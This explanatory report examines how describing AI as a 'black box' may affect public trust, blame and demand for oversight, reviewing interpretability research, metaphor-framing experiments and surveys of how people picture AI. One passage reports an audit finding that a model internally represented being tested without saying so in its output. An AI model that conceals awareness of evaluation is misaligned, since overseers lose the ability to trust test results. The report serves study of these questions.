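# How public descriptions of AI as a black box affect trust, blame and support for oversight

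## What people mean when they call AI a black box

In engineering, a black box is a device whose inputs and outputs an observer can see but whose workings are hidden. Journalists, company executives and researchers often apply the phrase to artificial intelligence (AI) to tell the public that nobody understands how AI systems reach their results, not even the people who build them. A black-box description is any statement or metaphor with that message. Opacity means that a system's workings are in fact hidden or hard to understand, for whatever reason, which may not be true of every system described as a black box.

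Researchers have seldom tested how hearing AI called a black box affects people. Any answer depends on what the description means and how much of it is true.

### How a learned model differs from written rules

Ordinary software follows instructions that a programmer wrote. A bank might program its software to reject any loan applicant whose monthly debt payments exceed 40 percent of income. When the bank rejects someone under this rule, an employee who can read code can find the line that caused the rejection and give the reason, even if the rule is a bad one.

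A learned model comes about differently. The bank collects records of past loans, each with the applicant's details and a note of whether the borrower repaid. The model is a long formula full of adjustable numbers, called weights, which start out random. A training program runs one record through the formula, compares the resulting score with what the borrower actually did, and nudges each weight slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller. It repeats this step a very large number of times. In a neural network, the kind of model behind today's chatbots, the formula consists of layers of small units called neurons, and a typical neuron computes

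a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

Here the x's are the neuron's inputs, the w's are its weights, b is one more learned number, f is a simple fixed function, and a is the output, or activation. This output passes to the next layer.

The developer can print out every weight and activation, and could in principle redo the whole calculation by hand, but the printout doesn't show why the model gave a particular score. Nobody wrote a rule about debt or income, and each weight affects the score only in combination with all the others. A model with a dozen weights, one for each question on the application form, is still easy to read, but one with many layers and billions of weights is not.

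Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, drew the same contrast for general readers in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). He wrote that a food delivery app lets a customer tip the driver because a programmer put that function in. But when a generative AI system summarizes a financial document, its makers have no idea "at a specific or precise level" why it uses one word and not another. Amodei credits his colleague Chris Olah with saying that such systems are grown more than they are built. Developers set the conditions, but the structure that results is hard to predict or explain. In a footnote, Amodei adds that people understand many other systems, such as economies and snowflakes, in principle but not in detail.

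### Three sources of opacity

Complexity is only one reason people may be unable to see how a system decides. In *How the machine thinks*, an article on systems that classify and rank people and things, such as spam filters and credit scores, Jenna Burrell (2016) distinguished three sources of opacity: deliberate secrecy by companies or states, the public's lack of technical expertise, and the characteristics of machine learning combined with the scale at which it operates. For example, a loan applicant who asks why a bank turned her down because of a computed score could encounter all three.

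The bank may know how its formula reached a decision but decline to explain it, because the formula is a trade secret or because applicants might learn to game it. Secrecy makes even a five-line formula as opaque to an applicant as a neural network. The remedy is disclosure, through a law that requires the bank to state its reasons or gives an outside auditor access.

Now suppose the bank publishes everything, but she, like most people, can't understand the file. Further disclosure wouldn't help her. Education would help in the long run. In the short run, it would help to have someone read the file for her, such as a consumer group or an expert witness.

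Finally, suppose she hires a specialist who has every number in the model and still cannot say why the application was rejected. Neither openness nor training solves this problem, which comes from technical complexity. The remaining options are to research how to interpret such models or to bar lenders from using a model for this purpose until they can explain its decisions. Such restrictions already exist. Amodei gives mortgage assessment as an example of a field where the law requires explainable decisions and so keeps opaque models out.

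Real systems are often opaque for more than one of these reasons. The leading chatbots are complex, and most also have weights that their owners keep secret. The phrase "black box" doesn't distinguish between these reasons, while the stronger claim that nobody understands AI refers only to complexity. This emphasis matters because complexity is the one source of opacity that disclosure seems unable to reduce. Someone who hears the claim could conclude that nothing can be disclosed, even when a company is choosing to withhold information.

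### How true the description is in late 2026

As of December 2026, researchers can interpret many parts of a large model, but nobody can fully explain why a model produced a particular answer. The field that works on this problem is called interpretability. A related term, explainability, is the extent to which someone can explain the reasons for a system's output in terms a person can follow.

Early interpretability researchers studied image models and found neurons that responded to recognizable things, including one that detected cars by the wheels underneath. Language models were harder to interpret. Amodei recalls that a few neurons made sense immediately, but the vast majority looked like a jumble of unrelated words and concepts. Researchers then trained a second model to separate the jumble into clearer units, called features. Anthropic found more than 30 million of them in one mid-sized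 commercial model, and thought that even a small model might contain a billion concepts. Its researchers could also trace some short sequences of steps. For example, when a user asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a feature for Texas becomes active, and then one for Austin.

Newer tools produce ordinary text. Anthropic tells general readers on its research page that models "talk in words but think in numbers", and *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a way to translate those numbers, called activations. One model turns an activation into a written description, and another tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. If the rebuilt version is close to the original, the description must carry real information about it. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its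 release, the method found cases where the model's internal state represented that it was being tested but its output did not mention this. The training rewards accurate rebuilding but does not directly reward faithful descriptions, so the researchers checked their findings by other methods.

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), by Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, makes the most optimistic case. Cammarata argues that the apparent jumble is largely a misreading and that most neurons are understandable as they stand. The essay counts a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "neuron poles." Preliminary audits of one open model, Qwen3-32B, suggested that roughly 90 percent of these poles have one main job, about 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI had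 put the interpretable share of neurons at about 1.7 percent by its most generous measure. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on what counts as a single job.

Two later studies broadly agree. A good short description of a neuron should predict when the neuron fires. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested this on another open model and got 95 percent accuracy in telling passages that activate a neuron from random text. They also concede that some neurons have several distinct functions. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to a model's output. One neuron in a Llama model adds the name John both for a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. In at most about 1 percent of sampled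 cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. Facts were spread over many neurons, but those neurons generally stood for related concepts, so the facts were still readable.

Labeling a model's parts is still far from explaining its answers. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a group posting as inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token (a word or piece of a word) to keep their predictions nearly the same. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the number rises from about 14,000 in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest. Even if every one of those neurons had a clear label, a loan applicant or a judge could not use an explanation with 286,000 parts for each token. The group has not yet run its planned test of the 90 percent figure. Secrecy also hinders the research that might reduce this complexity. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty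 of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) observes that outsiders do not know whether the results carry over to the leading companies' unpublished designs.

Some interpretability researchers have adopted less ambitious goals. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Nanda, Engels and colleagues reported that their team at Google DeepMind had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering toward problems it could solve directly. Anthropic's team had long aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully, but Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 3, 2026) announced a shift toward work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One stated reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their output reveals less than it used to. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* argues that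 full understanding is still worth pursuing and that the field keeps finding simpler and more faithful accounts of how models compute.

### Where the public meets the description

The law professor Frank Pasquale did much to spread the phrase with the 2015 book *The Black Box Society*, about the hidden methods that finance firms, search engines and data brokers use to rank and score people. Pasquale mainly objected to secrecy. The companies knew a great deal about individuals, but individuals could not find out how the companies judged them.

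Ten years later the emphasis had moved to complexity, and AI developers themselves were saying that they did not understand their systems. Amodei wrote that people outside the field are often "surprised and alarmed" to learn this, that they are right to be concerned, and that this lack of understanding is essentially unprecedented in the history of technology. He attributes the picture of models as inscrutable "black boxes" to an older conventional wisdom that understanding them was impossible, a view he thinks research is overturning. He describes Olah's research program as an early attempt to open the box. The essay's goal is for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. The headline in the newsletter Ben's Bites, *Anthropic CEO wants to open the black box of AI models* (2025), suggests a larger goal. Amodei compares interpretability to medical imaging, and a doctor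 can find most tumors with a scan without being able to explain how the body works. Similarly, a tool could detect most of a model's problems without explaining how the model works.

Coverage of Cammarata's essay made similar simplifications. The Chinese outlet DeepTech深科技 asked in its headline, *AI黑箱要被AI破解了？* (2026), whether AI was about to crack the AI black box, and went on to say that the functions of 90 percent of neurons can be explained. The headline left out the single open model behind the figure and the label of working hypothesis. A month later, the American outlet The Information covered the same line of work under the headline *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* (2026). People who follow the subject through headlines will sometimes read that the box is shut and sometimes that it is about to open, but rarely that researchers can read parts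 of it.

*AI is Like…* (2023), Matthijs Maas's review for the Institute for Law & AI, collects 55 analogies that experts, policymakers and the public have used for AI. It lists "black box" among the terms for what AI is, alongside "brain", "alien" and "supernatural entity". According to Maas, the phrase draws policymakers' attention to opacity, the limits of explanation, the risk of losing human control and a lack of accountability. It may also play down the human decisions and value judgments behind a system, and present the technology as monolithic, incomprehensible and unalterable. The phrase could therefore increase support for rules by making people worry about accountability, or reduce it by making the technology seem impossible to change. Maas drew the phrase's implications for policymakers from the literature on law and policy, and did not test how it affects listeners.

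### Terms and possible effects

Metaphor framing means describing an issue in terms of something else, so that some causes and remedies seem more natural than others. If a newspaper calls a bank's loan model a black box, the obvious remedy is to open it, but if it calls the model a judge, readers may think of due process and a right of appeal. A mental model, or folk theory, is a person's working idea of how a system produces its results. People can get one from a metaphor, but they also bring comparisons of their own.

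Trust is the willingness to rely on a system or an institution. Trust in an AI system, in its maker and in a regulator are separate, and a loan applicant might accept an AI system's score while distrusting the bank. Demand for oversight is support for laws, audits, testing, disclosure or human review of AI systems. Fatalism is the belief that nobody can influence the course of AI, so action is pointless. Some researchers measure it through collective efficacy, the belief that society or government can fix a problem. A low score indicates fatalism. A person can be fatalistic and still demand oversight, for example by favoring strict laws while expecting them to fail.

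Calling AI a black box could plausibly have four effects, and more than one could occur in the same audience. It could alarm people and make them want more oversight of a technology that its own makers cannot explain. It could inspire awe, so that people trust a system more because its workings seem beyond human understanding. It could shift blame for harm among the user, the organization that deploys the system, the developer and the system itself. For example, it could help a bank argue that nobody could have foreseen what its model would do. People could also become resigned if they conclude that nobody can control AI because nobody understands it.

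## Experiments on whether metaphors change policy opinions

Researchers have tested metaphors for crime, elections, the economy and immigration much more thoroughly than metaphors for AI. Their experiments give an idea of how much a metaphor can change people's views on policy, and so how much calling AI a "black box" might. The best-known ones are about rising crime in a fictional American city.

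### A beast or a virus

In *Metaphors We Think With*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011) first asked 28 people what a city should do about a literal virus or wild beast. People wanted to find the source of the virus and stop its spread, for example with a vaccine or a hygiene campaign. They wanted to catch the beast and then kill or cage it. If people carry these ideas over to crime, describing crime as a virus should push them toward social reform, and describing it as a beast should push them toward police and prisons.

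In the first experiment, 485 students at two California universities read a short report about crime in the city of Addison. Half read that crime was a "wild beast preying on" the city and "lurking in" every neighborhood, and the other half read that it was a "virus infecting" the city and "plaguing" every neighborhood. The rest of the report was identical, and said that in three years reported crimes had risen from 46,177 to more than 55,000, and murders from 330 to more than 500. The students then wrote down what they thought Addison should do.

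Two coders sorted the answers without knowing which version each student had read. They counted more police, harsher penalties and new jails as enforcement, and looking for root causes or improving schools, health care or the economy as reform. An answer that gave equal weight to both added half a point to each category. Enforcement accounted for 74 percent of answers from students who had read that crime was a beast and 56 percent from those who had read that it was a virus. The students were also asked to underline the part of the report that had influenced them most. Only 3 percent marked the metaphor, and most marked the statistics, which were the same in both versions.

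Four online experiments followed, each with roughly 170 to 250 people in the analysis. In three, readers saw a new report that called crime either "a beast ravaging the city of Addison" or a virus, with no other difference in wording. In the other, readers gave a synonym for "beast" or "virus" and then read a report containing neither word. In the last two experiments, readers chose which of four subjects to investigate further: schools, the economy, the police or the prisons. The table shows the percentage of each group that favored enforcement.

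| Where readers met the word | What they did | Beast | Virus |
|---|---|---|---|
| In several phrases of the report | Proposed a solution | 74 | 56 |
| In the opening sentence | Proposed a solution | 71 | 54 |
| In a synonym task before the report | Proposed a solution | 64 | 65 |
| In the opening sentence | Chose a subject to investigate | 40 | 22 |
| In the closing sentence | Chose a subject to investigate | 31 | 36 |

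The word had no detectable effect when readers saw it outside the report or at its end. Thibodeau and Boroditsky concluded that an early metaphor gives readers a structure for interpreting what follows, such as a remark that the city's "defense systems have weakened."

Many people in the second experiment had asked for more police, which could mean prevention as well as punishment. The researchers reclassified those answers using a follow-up question about the role of a police officer, and the gap grew from 17 points to 22 (59 percent against 37). They also found gaps of 8 to 9 points between Republicans and everyone else and between men and women, smaller than the 18 to 22 points associated with changing one word.

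That comparison overstates the effect of a single metaphor, because the 18 to 22 points are the difference between two metaphors that push opinion in opposite directions. No group read a plain version. A comparison with one would matter most here, since a journalist deciding whether to call AI a black box is usually choosing between a metaphor and a plain description.

### A failed replication and a reply

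Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, added a group that read "Crime is a problem." They followed a later version of the experiment, in which people rank five policies: street patrols, longer prison sentences, neighborhood watch programs, school reform, and welfare and jobs. Like Thibodeau and Boroditsky, they counted the first three as enforcement. Each person's score was the number of enforcement policies among their top two choices. Some groups read a report without phrases such as "defense systems," in case these had been reinforcing the metaphor.

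Steen and his coauthors ran the experiment four times, once in Dutch and three times in English, and the metaphor made no difference in any of them. The first three runs were too small to rule out a small effect. The fourth run, with 1,026 people, was designed to detect one, and its average scores were 1.05 for the beast, 1.09 for the virus and 1.10 for the plain "problem."

In two of the experiments, people ranked the policies both before and after reading, and their opinions did change. Among the Americans, the average score rose from 0.75 to 1.15, whichever version they had read. Reading about a crime problem seems to have made people favor enforcement more, with or without a metaphor. Some of the rise may come from the questions, because the first ranking was about the country's top ten cities and the second was about Addison, where crime was increasing fast.

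Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015), in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, replied that neighborhood watch programs were in the wrong policy category. On a scale from 0 (pure reform) to 100 (pure enforcement), people rated the programs at 59 in 2011, but new raters put them at 37 in 2014. Thibodeau and Boroditsky therefore reclassified the programs as reform and reanalyzed the relevant groups from the largest of the four experiments together with 526 new participants. Enforcement was now the first choice of 34.0 percent of people who had read crime described as a beast and 29.6 percent of those who had read it described as a virus.

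The argument for reclassifying neighborhood watch is reasonable, but the result depends on it. Under the old classification, the same pooled data suggested the opposite, that the virus metaphor made people favor enforcement. Neighborhood watch was also the only policy whose popularity clearly differed between the groups, with 32 percent of virus readers and 20 percent of beast readers putting it first. The option mentioned "community outreach" as well, so it didn't fit cleanly into either category.

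Another experiment avoided the problem by offering 521 people only two policies, street patrols and school reform. Among people who read the beast metaphor, 61.0 percent supported patrols, compared with 53.4 percent of those who read the virus metaphor. This is better evidence because the two policies are easy to classify, but it is still not strong. If the metaphor had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 4 times in 100.

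In their reply, Thibodeau and Boroditsky put the effect at 5 to 7 points, about a third of the earlier figure, and the gap between Republicans and other people at 10 to 20 points. They also objected to "problem" as a neutral comparison, because raters thought it made crime sound much less severe than "beast" or "virus" did. A difference between the groups might therefore reflect severity rather than metaphor. This objection matters for a theory of how metaphors work, but it matters less to someone choosing between a vivid word and a dull one for a headline, because that choice includes all the differences between the words.

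*A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning* (Christmann and Göhring, 2016) found only limited support for the effect, though it is often counted as a success. In the study, 115 students and graduates read a translation of the original report, and those whose version used the beast metaphor proposed enforcement more often. The difference was significant only on a one-tailed test, which looks for an effect in the predicted direction alone, and only when the researchers excluded the quarter of answers that mixed reform and enforcement equally, which the original study had included.

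The crime experiments therefore suggest that two metaphors implying opposite policies lead to slightly different policy opinions. They do not show that readers of either metaphor hold different opinions from readers of a plain report.

### Pooled estimates

Crime is only one subject, and a few experiments can overstate or understate an effect. *Metaphorical framing in political discourse through words vs. concepts* (Brugman, Burgers and Vis, 2019) combined 91 studies with 34,783 participants. Every study compared a metaphorical political message with a non-metaphorical one. The four experiments by Steen and colleagues qualified, but the 2011 crime experiments did not because they had no non-metaphorical version.

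The analysis expresses each effect as Cohen's d, which measures a difference between groups against the ordinary spread of opinion:

d = (average with the metaphor − average without it) / standard deviation

Across all the studies, the effect size (d) was 0.11 in the direction the metaphor implied. If opinions follow a bell curve, about 54 percent of people who read the metaphor would score above the average of those who did not, compared with 50 percent if it had no effect.

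This average combines two kinds of study. In 55 of them, researchers changed individual words, describing the euro crisis, for example, as "under fire" or "losing ground." These metaphorical words had an effect of only 0.04. In the other 36, a comparison shaped the whole message, whether or not its words were metaphorical. For example, a news story can treat an election as a game just by focusing on who is ahead in the polls. These metaphorical concepts had an effect of 0.22.

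On these figures, using the phrase "black box" in an otherwise ordinary article should have very little effect. An article built around the idea that nobody can see inside the machine might have more. But such an article also gives readers different information from a plain version, so some of the larger effect may come from that information rather than from the metaphor. Metaphorical concepts were also about half as effective on science and education (0.11) as on other topics (0.23), and AI could easily belong to the group with the smaller effect.

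Metaphors had a larger effect on beliefs, such as how threatening a problem is or who is to blame for it (0.29), than on attitudes, such as which policy to prefer (0.10). The gap was wider for metaphorical words, with an effect of 0.27 on beliefs and 0.03 on attitudes, though the figure for beliefs comes from 16 studies and is imprecise. There was no reliable effect on what people intended to do. Calling AI a black box could therefore change how dangerous people think it is, or whom they hold responsible, without changing which laws they want.

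Even these modest numbers may be too high, because two of three statistical checks suggested that small studies were more likely to be published if they found large effects. The average effect was 0.13 in journal articles and 0.05 in dissertations, conference papers and book chapters, although that difference could be due to chance.

Claims that metaphors have great political power often rest on critical analyses of political language rather than experiments. In *The Effects of Metaphorical Framing on Political Persuasion* (2017), Boeynaems, Burgers and colleagues reviewed 109 studies, comparing such analyses with studies that measure people's responses. Findings from the two approaches differed on whether metaphors have an effect, in which direction and how strongly. The analyses of language typically reported strong effects, but they also tended to deal with harsher, real-life metaphors,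 which may explain part of the difference.

### When a metaphor has more effect

Even if the average effect is small, the effect on some audiences could be sizable. People seem to rely more on a metaphor when they know little about the subject. *Communicating telecom fraud risk in anti-telefraud messages* (Liu and Chen, 2023) describes an earlier experiment in which comparing a company's bankruptcy to a car crash led people to blame its chief executive more. The effect was weaker among people who felt confident that they understood bankruptcies. The paper also summarizes research that found crime metaphors less persuasive among people with firm views on how to deal with crime.

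This might help explain the conflicting crime results, since Steen and colleagues suggest that readers may already understand crime well enough to need no metaphor. It also gives some reason to expect a larger effect from "black box," because few people know in detail how a neural network works. But the evidence for this condition is thin. Brugman and colleagues could not check it across their 91 studies because too few had measured political knowledge.

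A metaphor also can't raise support for a policy much when that support is already near the top of the scale. Liu and Chen showed Chinese adults messages that called loan fraud an enemy, a virus or simply an issue. One experiment (470 people) used a long message full of expressions that matched the metaphor, and the other (482 people) used a short message in which only one word differed between versions. Neither metaphor changed how much priority people thought the government should give to the problem, but average support was already 9.87 out of 11 in the first experiment and 9.32 in the second. An effect of calling AI a black box could similarly go undetected where most people already favor rules for AI.

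The one positive result fits the point about knowledge. Among people who had not experienced telecom fraud, either themselves or through someone close to them, the short message about an enemy raised the perceived severity of loan fraud from 8.41 to 9.10. But this was one of many comparisons, and the test of whether experience changed the metaphor's effect was not significant at the usual threshold.

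Metaphor and exaggeration can also make a statement less persuasive. Boeynaems, Burgers and Konijn found this in *When figurative frames decrease political persuasion*, which tested both in anti-immigration statements in two experiments with about 400 people each. Voters differed in how they responded. Similarly, a phrase about AI that alarms one reader might seem like hype to another.

The last condition is that the metaphor should suggest something to do. "Beast" and "virus" suited an experiment because people largely agreed on how to handle the literal threat. Other metaphors suggest that nothing can be done. In an example from Brugman and colleagues, theory predicts that people who hear about an economic "storm" will see the trouble as beyond anyone's control, while people who hear about a "debt virus" will expect politicians to cure it. The "black box" metaphor would encourage fatalism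 if it works like "storm" and demand for oversight if it works like "virus".

### Which remedy "black box" implies

The phrase "black box" is harder to interpret than either of these, because people can reasonably respond to a closed box in several ways. They can open it, which for AI would mean disclosure, outside audits or research into how models work. They can refuse to use it for some decisions, such as mortgage approvals. Or they can keep using it unopened, as most people do with a television.

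Engineers routinely test devices without looking inside them. Someone who thinks of a black box this way might want strict testing of AI systems and care little about explanations. Others might conclude that nothing can be done about a system they can't see inside. Many people will also think of an aircraft's flight recorder, the black box that investigators open after a crash to learn what went wrong.

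These readings could cancel out in an experiment. If the phrase made some people want audits, made others want a ban and left the rest indifferent, average support for regulation might hardly change even though many individuals had changed their minds. The crime research had a milder version of this problem. When Thibodeau and Boroditsky asked people to match policies to metaphors, the answers were less clear-cut for the virus than for the beast, perhaps because people also talk about fighting viruses. Researchers would need to know which policies people associate with a black box before they could interpret an average, and they could use the same matching task to find out.

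The metaphor is also only part of the black-box description. Every version of the Addison report gave readers the same facts, so the researchers could isolate the effect of a word. But telling people that an AI system's own makers cannot explain its decisions may give them a new fact. In the American before-and-after experiment by Steen and colleagues, reading the report moved opinion by about half a standard deviation, while the choice of metaphor made no measurable difference. If the same holds for AI, the claim that nobody understands it could affect opinion a good deal more than the words "black box."

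## What people say AI is like and how they think it works

People who have no idea how a chatbot works can still assume that its builders know. They lack technical expertise, one of Burrell's sources of opacity, but they do not hold the black-box view that nobody knows how it works. Hearing that nobody understands AI could alarm them, but it would add little for people who already believed it.

When people describe AI in their own words, they usually compare it to something familiar, and many give a definite, if mistaken, account of how it works. They seldom describe it as unknowable, though researchers sometimes assume that people already see AI as a black box. For example, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) write in *Users' Mental Models of Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems* that most users still regard chatbots as a "black-box" because they do not understand how chatbots really work.

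### Twenty metaphors for AI

In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025) asked Americans for "the best metaphor for how AI works" and had them complete the sentence "AI is like ___ because ___" in their own words. The researchers recruited about 1,000 people a month through the online platform Prolific, in 12 of the 16 months from May 2023 to August 2024. The 12,933 participants closely matched the US population in gender, ethnicity, education and age. After exclusions, including 276 answers that closely resembled ChatGPT's own, 11,790 metaphors remained.

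The researchers sorted the answers by using a language model to turn each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A clustering program grouped answers with similar embeddings into 50 clusters, which the researchers merged by hand into 20 "dominant metaphors." About 90 percent of the answers fit one of the 20. The table shows each metaphor's share of the answers. Its four rows are a rough grouping that was not part of the original analysis.

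| Type of comparison | Metaphors (percentage of answers) |
|---|---|
| Devices and reference sources | Tool (10), search engine (9), computer (7), library (5) |
| Minds and people | Brain (10), assistant (8), child (4), teacher (3), friend (2), thief (0.5) |
| Mysterious beings and places | Genie (4), unexplored realm (2), god (1), folklore character (1) |
| Other | Robot (8), future shaper (5), mirror (4), synthesizer (3), lifeform (2), animal (2) |

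"Black box" is not among the 20 metaphors. The closest are the mysterious ones, which make up about 8 percent of the answers, while nearly a third compare AI to a tool, a search engine, a computer or a library. Even the mysterious metaphors are mostly about what AI can do. People who chose a genie tended to write about abilities that seemed magical. Only the "unexplored realm" is close to the black-box view. One participant compared AI to the ocean because there is "so much uncertainty and so much to discover," though explorers can gradually map an ocean.

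The 8 percent doesn't measure how many people find AI mysterious. Each person had to give one metaphor and a reason for it after the word "because", so even someone who thought nobody knows how AI works had to come up with a comparison. Someone who wrote "calculator" might also have agreed, if asked, that AI's makers can't explain its answers.

Other open questions have produced similar answers. In February 2026, Pew Research Center asked 5,119 US adults which technology first came to mind when they thought of AI (*What do Americans think AI is?*, 2026). Chatbots were the most common answer at 29 percent, followed by robots and science fiction at 8 percent. No category about mystery reached the 3 percent needed to appear in the published chart, but people asked to name a technology were unlikely to give such an answer. In *Metaphorical perceptions of secondary school students*, teenagers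 compared generative AI to a friend, a brain and a wise person.

### How warm the mysterious images are

Cheng and her coauthors also scored every metaphor for human-likeness, warmth and competence. For human-likeness, they replaced "AI" in the sentence with a blank and had a language model estimate which pronoun would fill it:

A = log [P("he" or "she") / P("it")]

Here P is the probability the model gives to the pronouns. "He is a teacher" is more likely than "It is a teacher," so A is above zero and the metaphor counts as human-like.

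Warmth means seeming friendly, kind and trustworthy, and competence means seeming capable and intelligent. The researchers started from 6,180 words that earlier work had tied to high or low levels of these qualities. They averaged the embeddings of the warm words and subtracted the average for the cold ones, which gave a direction in the space of meanings that runs from cold to warm. A metaphor's warmth is the cosine of the angle between its own embedding and that direction:

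warmth = cos(metaphor, warm direction)

Warmth and competence are both scored from −1 to 1. All of the 20 dominant metaphors except "thief" had average warmth scores above zero, including the four mysterious ones. All 20 had average competence scores above zero.

These scores are crude. The complaint "It grinds my gears" and the insult "Shoddy thief" both scored as warm, while a comparison with a detective who collects clues scored as cold. Averaging over hundreds of answers removes some of this noise, but only 141 people chose a god and 78 a folklore character. A score of zero may not be neutral either, so nearly everything scoring above it is weak evidence of affection for AI.

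The answers themselves are more convincing. Cheng and colleagues found that people who used "unexplored realm" metaphors wrote about discovery and "wonder and beauty" rather than fear of the unknown. The folklore characters included a fairy godmother who helps with whatever a person needs. Some answers were more guarded. One person, for example, chose a genie because it can create both positive and negative things. Still, most people who used mysterious images for AI do not seem to have meant them as warnings. A journalist who calls AI unknowable to alarm readers could therefore fascinate some of them instead.

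### Metaphors and trust

After giving a metaphor, participants answered three questions about their trust in AI and five about their willingness to use it. The researchers then added information in three steps to measure how much of the variation in these attitudes it explained.

| Information added | Trust in AI (percentage points) | Willingness to use AI (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Demographics, date and frequency of AI use | 12 | 10 |
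| The 20 dominant metaphors | 3 | 2 |
| Human-likeness, warmth and competence | 6 | 5 |
| Total (after rounding) | 21 | 18 |

About four-fifths of the variation in both attitudes remains unexplained, although the paper's abstract says that metaphors and perceptions "strongly predict" them. The abstract cites the total variation explained for each attitude, but more than half of each total comes from the first step. Knowing which of the 20 metaphors a person chose adds only 2 or 3 points.

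A few metaphors were linked to trust even after the researchers accounted for warmth, competence and human-likeness. People who compared AI to a god or a brain trusted it more, and people who compared it to a thief trusted it less. Only 57 people compared it to a thief, and their answers were mostly about copied work and lost jobs.

The link between "god" and trust may have nothing to do with opacity, so it is weak support for the idea that people trust AI more when it is beyond their understanding. In the quoted answers, participants praise a god's knowledge and say little about mystery. One chose a god because "It knows everything." The researchers group "god" with "library" and "brain" as images of a vast source of knowledge, and people don't usually think of a library as inscrutable.

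"Genie" is a better test because a genie's powers are inexplicable by definition. Its link with trust is inconsistent. Women and non-binary people chose it more often than men did and trusted AI less, while non-white participants chose it more often than white participants did and trusted AI more. These comparisons are between groups, so they don't show how much the people who wrote "genie" trusted AI. But they give no reason to think that seeing AI as magical generally goes with either trust or distrust.

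None of these links shows that a metaphor changes trust. In the crime experiments, Thibodeau and Boroditsky randomly assigned people to read "beast" or "virus," so a difference between the groups could come only from the wording or from chance. In the study by Cheng and her coauthors, people chose their own metaphors. People who already like AI will tend to pick flattering ones, and a useful experience with a chatbot could produce both the metaphor and the trust. Writing about a thief just before answering the trust questions could also have made some people answer more harshly. Cheng and her coauthors acknowledge this possibility and say their data cannot show how metaphors affect behavior. They also measured only trust in AI itself, not trust in its makers or demand for oversight.

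Americans' metaphors for AI changed over the 16 months. The share that was human-like rose by 34 percent. Across all the metaphors, average warmth rose by 41 percent and competence fell by 8 percent. Teachers, friends, assistants and gods became more common, while computers and search engines became less so. The shares for genies, folklore characters and unexplored realms showed no reliable trend. These figures are more than two years old, and chatbot use has grown since. According to Gizmodo's *Just 16% of Americans Believe AI Will Positively Impact Society*, Pew found that it rose from 33 percent of US adults in the summer of 2024 to half in 2026.

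### A wrong but simple picture

One reason people seldom describe AI as mysterious may be that they think they know roughly how it works. In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute and Tavern Research polled 2,301 US adults about AI and then released the full dataset. Punya Mishra's *How do people think AI works?* (2026) analyzed the questions about how chatbots work, including one that asked what AI is doing when it responds to a prompt.

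| Answer | Percentage |
|---|---|
| Looking up the exact answer in a database | 45 |
| Guessing which words should come next, from patterns it learned | 28 |
| Following a script of prewritten responses | 21 |
| Passing on an answer that a human in the background writes | 6 |

Mishra counts only the answer about guessing words as correct. On another question, about how AI systems learn to write, 39 percent correctly said the systems read huge amounts of text, while 33 percent said programmers wrote rules for how to write and 23 percent said people typed in answers to millions of questions.

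All the wrong answers describe something easy to understand. A person who believes that programmers wrote the rules is thinking of ordinary software, like a bank program that rejects anyone with too much debt, where an employee can find the line of code that caused a rejection. If a company declined to explain an AI's answer, this person would reasonably conclude that the company was hiding something or had not bothered to look. Hearing that even the makers cannot explain the answer might shock the person or sound like an excuse.

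Using chatbots does not seem to give people a more accurate idea of how they work. Among regular users, 27 percent chose the answer about guessing words and 44 percent chose the one about a database, almost the same as in the whole sample. Only 51 percent of all respondents knew that "hallucination" means an AI system makes things up, and non-users did slightly better than users (52 percent against 49 percent).

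The poll probably overstates how firmly people hold these beliefs. The four shares in the table add up to 100 percent, so respondents apparently could not answer that they had no idea or that nobody knows. Those without a view had to guess, and if everyone had guessed at random, about 25 percent would have answered correctly, not far below the actual 28 percent. The database's 45 percent share is well above 25 percent, which suggests that people find looking things up the most natural explanation. It does not show that nearly half the public already believed this before they were asked.

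The database answer is also less wrong than it used to be. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, notes that a model in a finished product may be connected to search tools and stored documents, whose contents the product feeds into the model along with the user's question. Someone who has watched a chatbot search the web has a fair reason to say that it looks things up, but would be wrong to think that it finds the exact answer ready-made, because the model still composes the text. Lin also lists "just autocomplete" as a misconception because it treats the way a model starts its training as a full account of what the finished system can do. On this view, the answer that Mishra marks as correct is incomplete too.

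Mishra suspects that people who believe in the database trust chatbots too much because they think they are getting verified facts. This is plausible, but the analysis does not compare the groups' trust in AI. The poll also included questions about attitudes toward AI, and the dataset is public, so other researchers could check whether people who believe in the database have different attitudes from everyone else. That would not show whether the belief or the attitudes came first.

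### How chatbot users explain what they see

Interviews and focus groups show how people form these ideas about AI. Researchers had earlier studied folk theories of social media, and Lin cites a 2017 paper by DeVito, Gergle and Birnholtz about Twitter users who resisted a change to the site's algorithm. Li, Kim and Lou (2026) held focus groups on generative AI chatbots for *Into the black box*. Participants built their theories by interpreting terms such as "machine learning," drawing conclusions from their own use of chatbots, and comparing chatbots to familiar objects. These theories influenced how they used the chatbots.

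If people work out what AI is from the terms they hear, they could build a folk theory from "black box" too. But they would interpret the term for themselves, as they do "machine learning," and might not arrive at the meaning AI developers intend.

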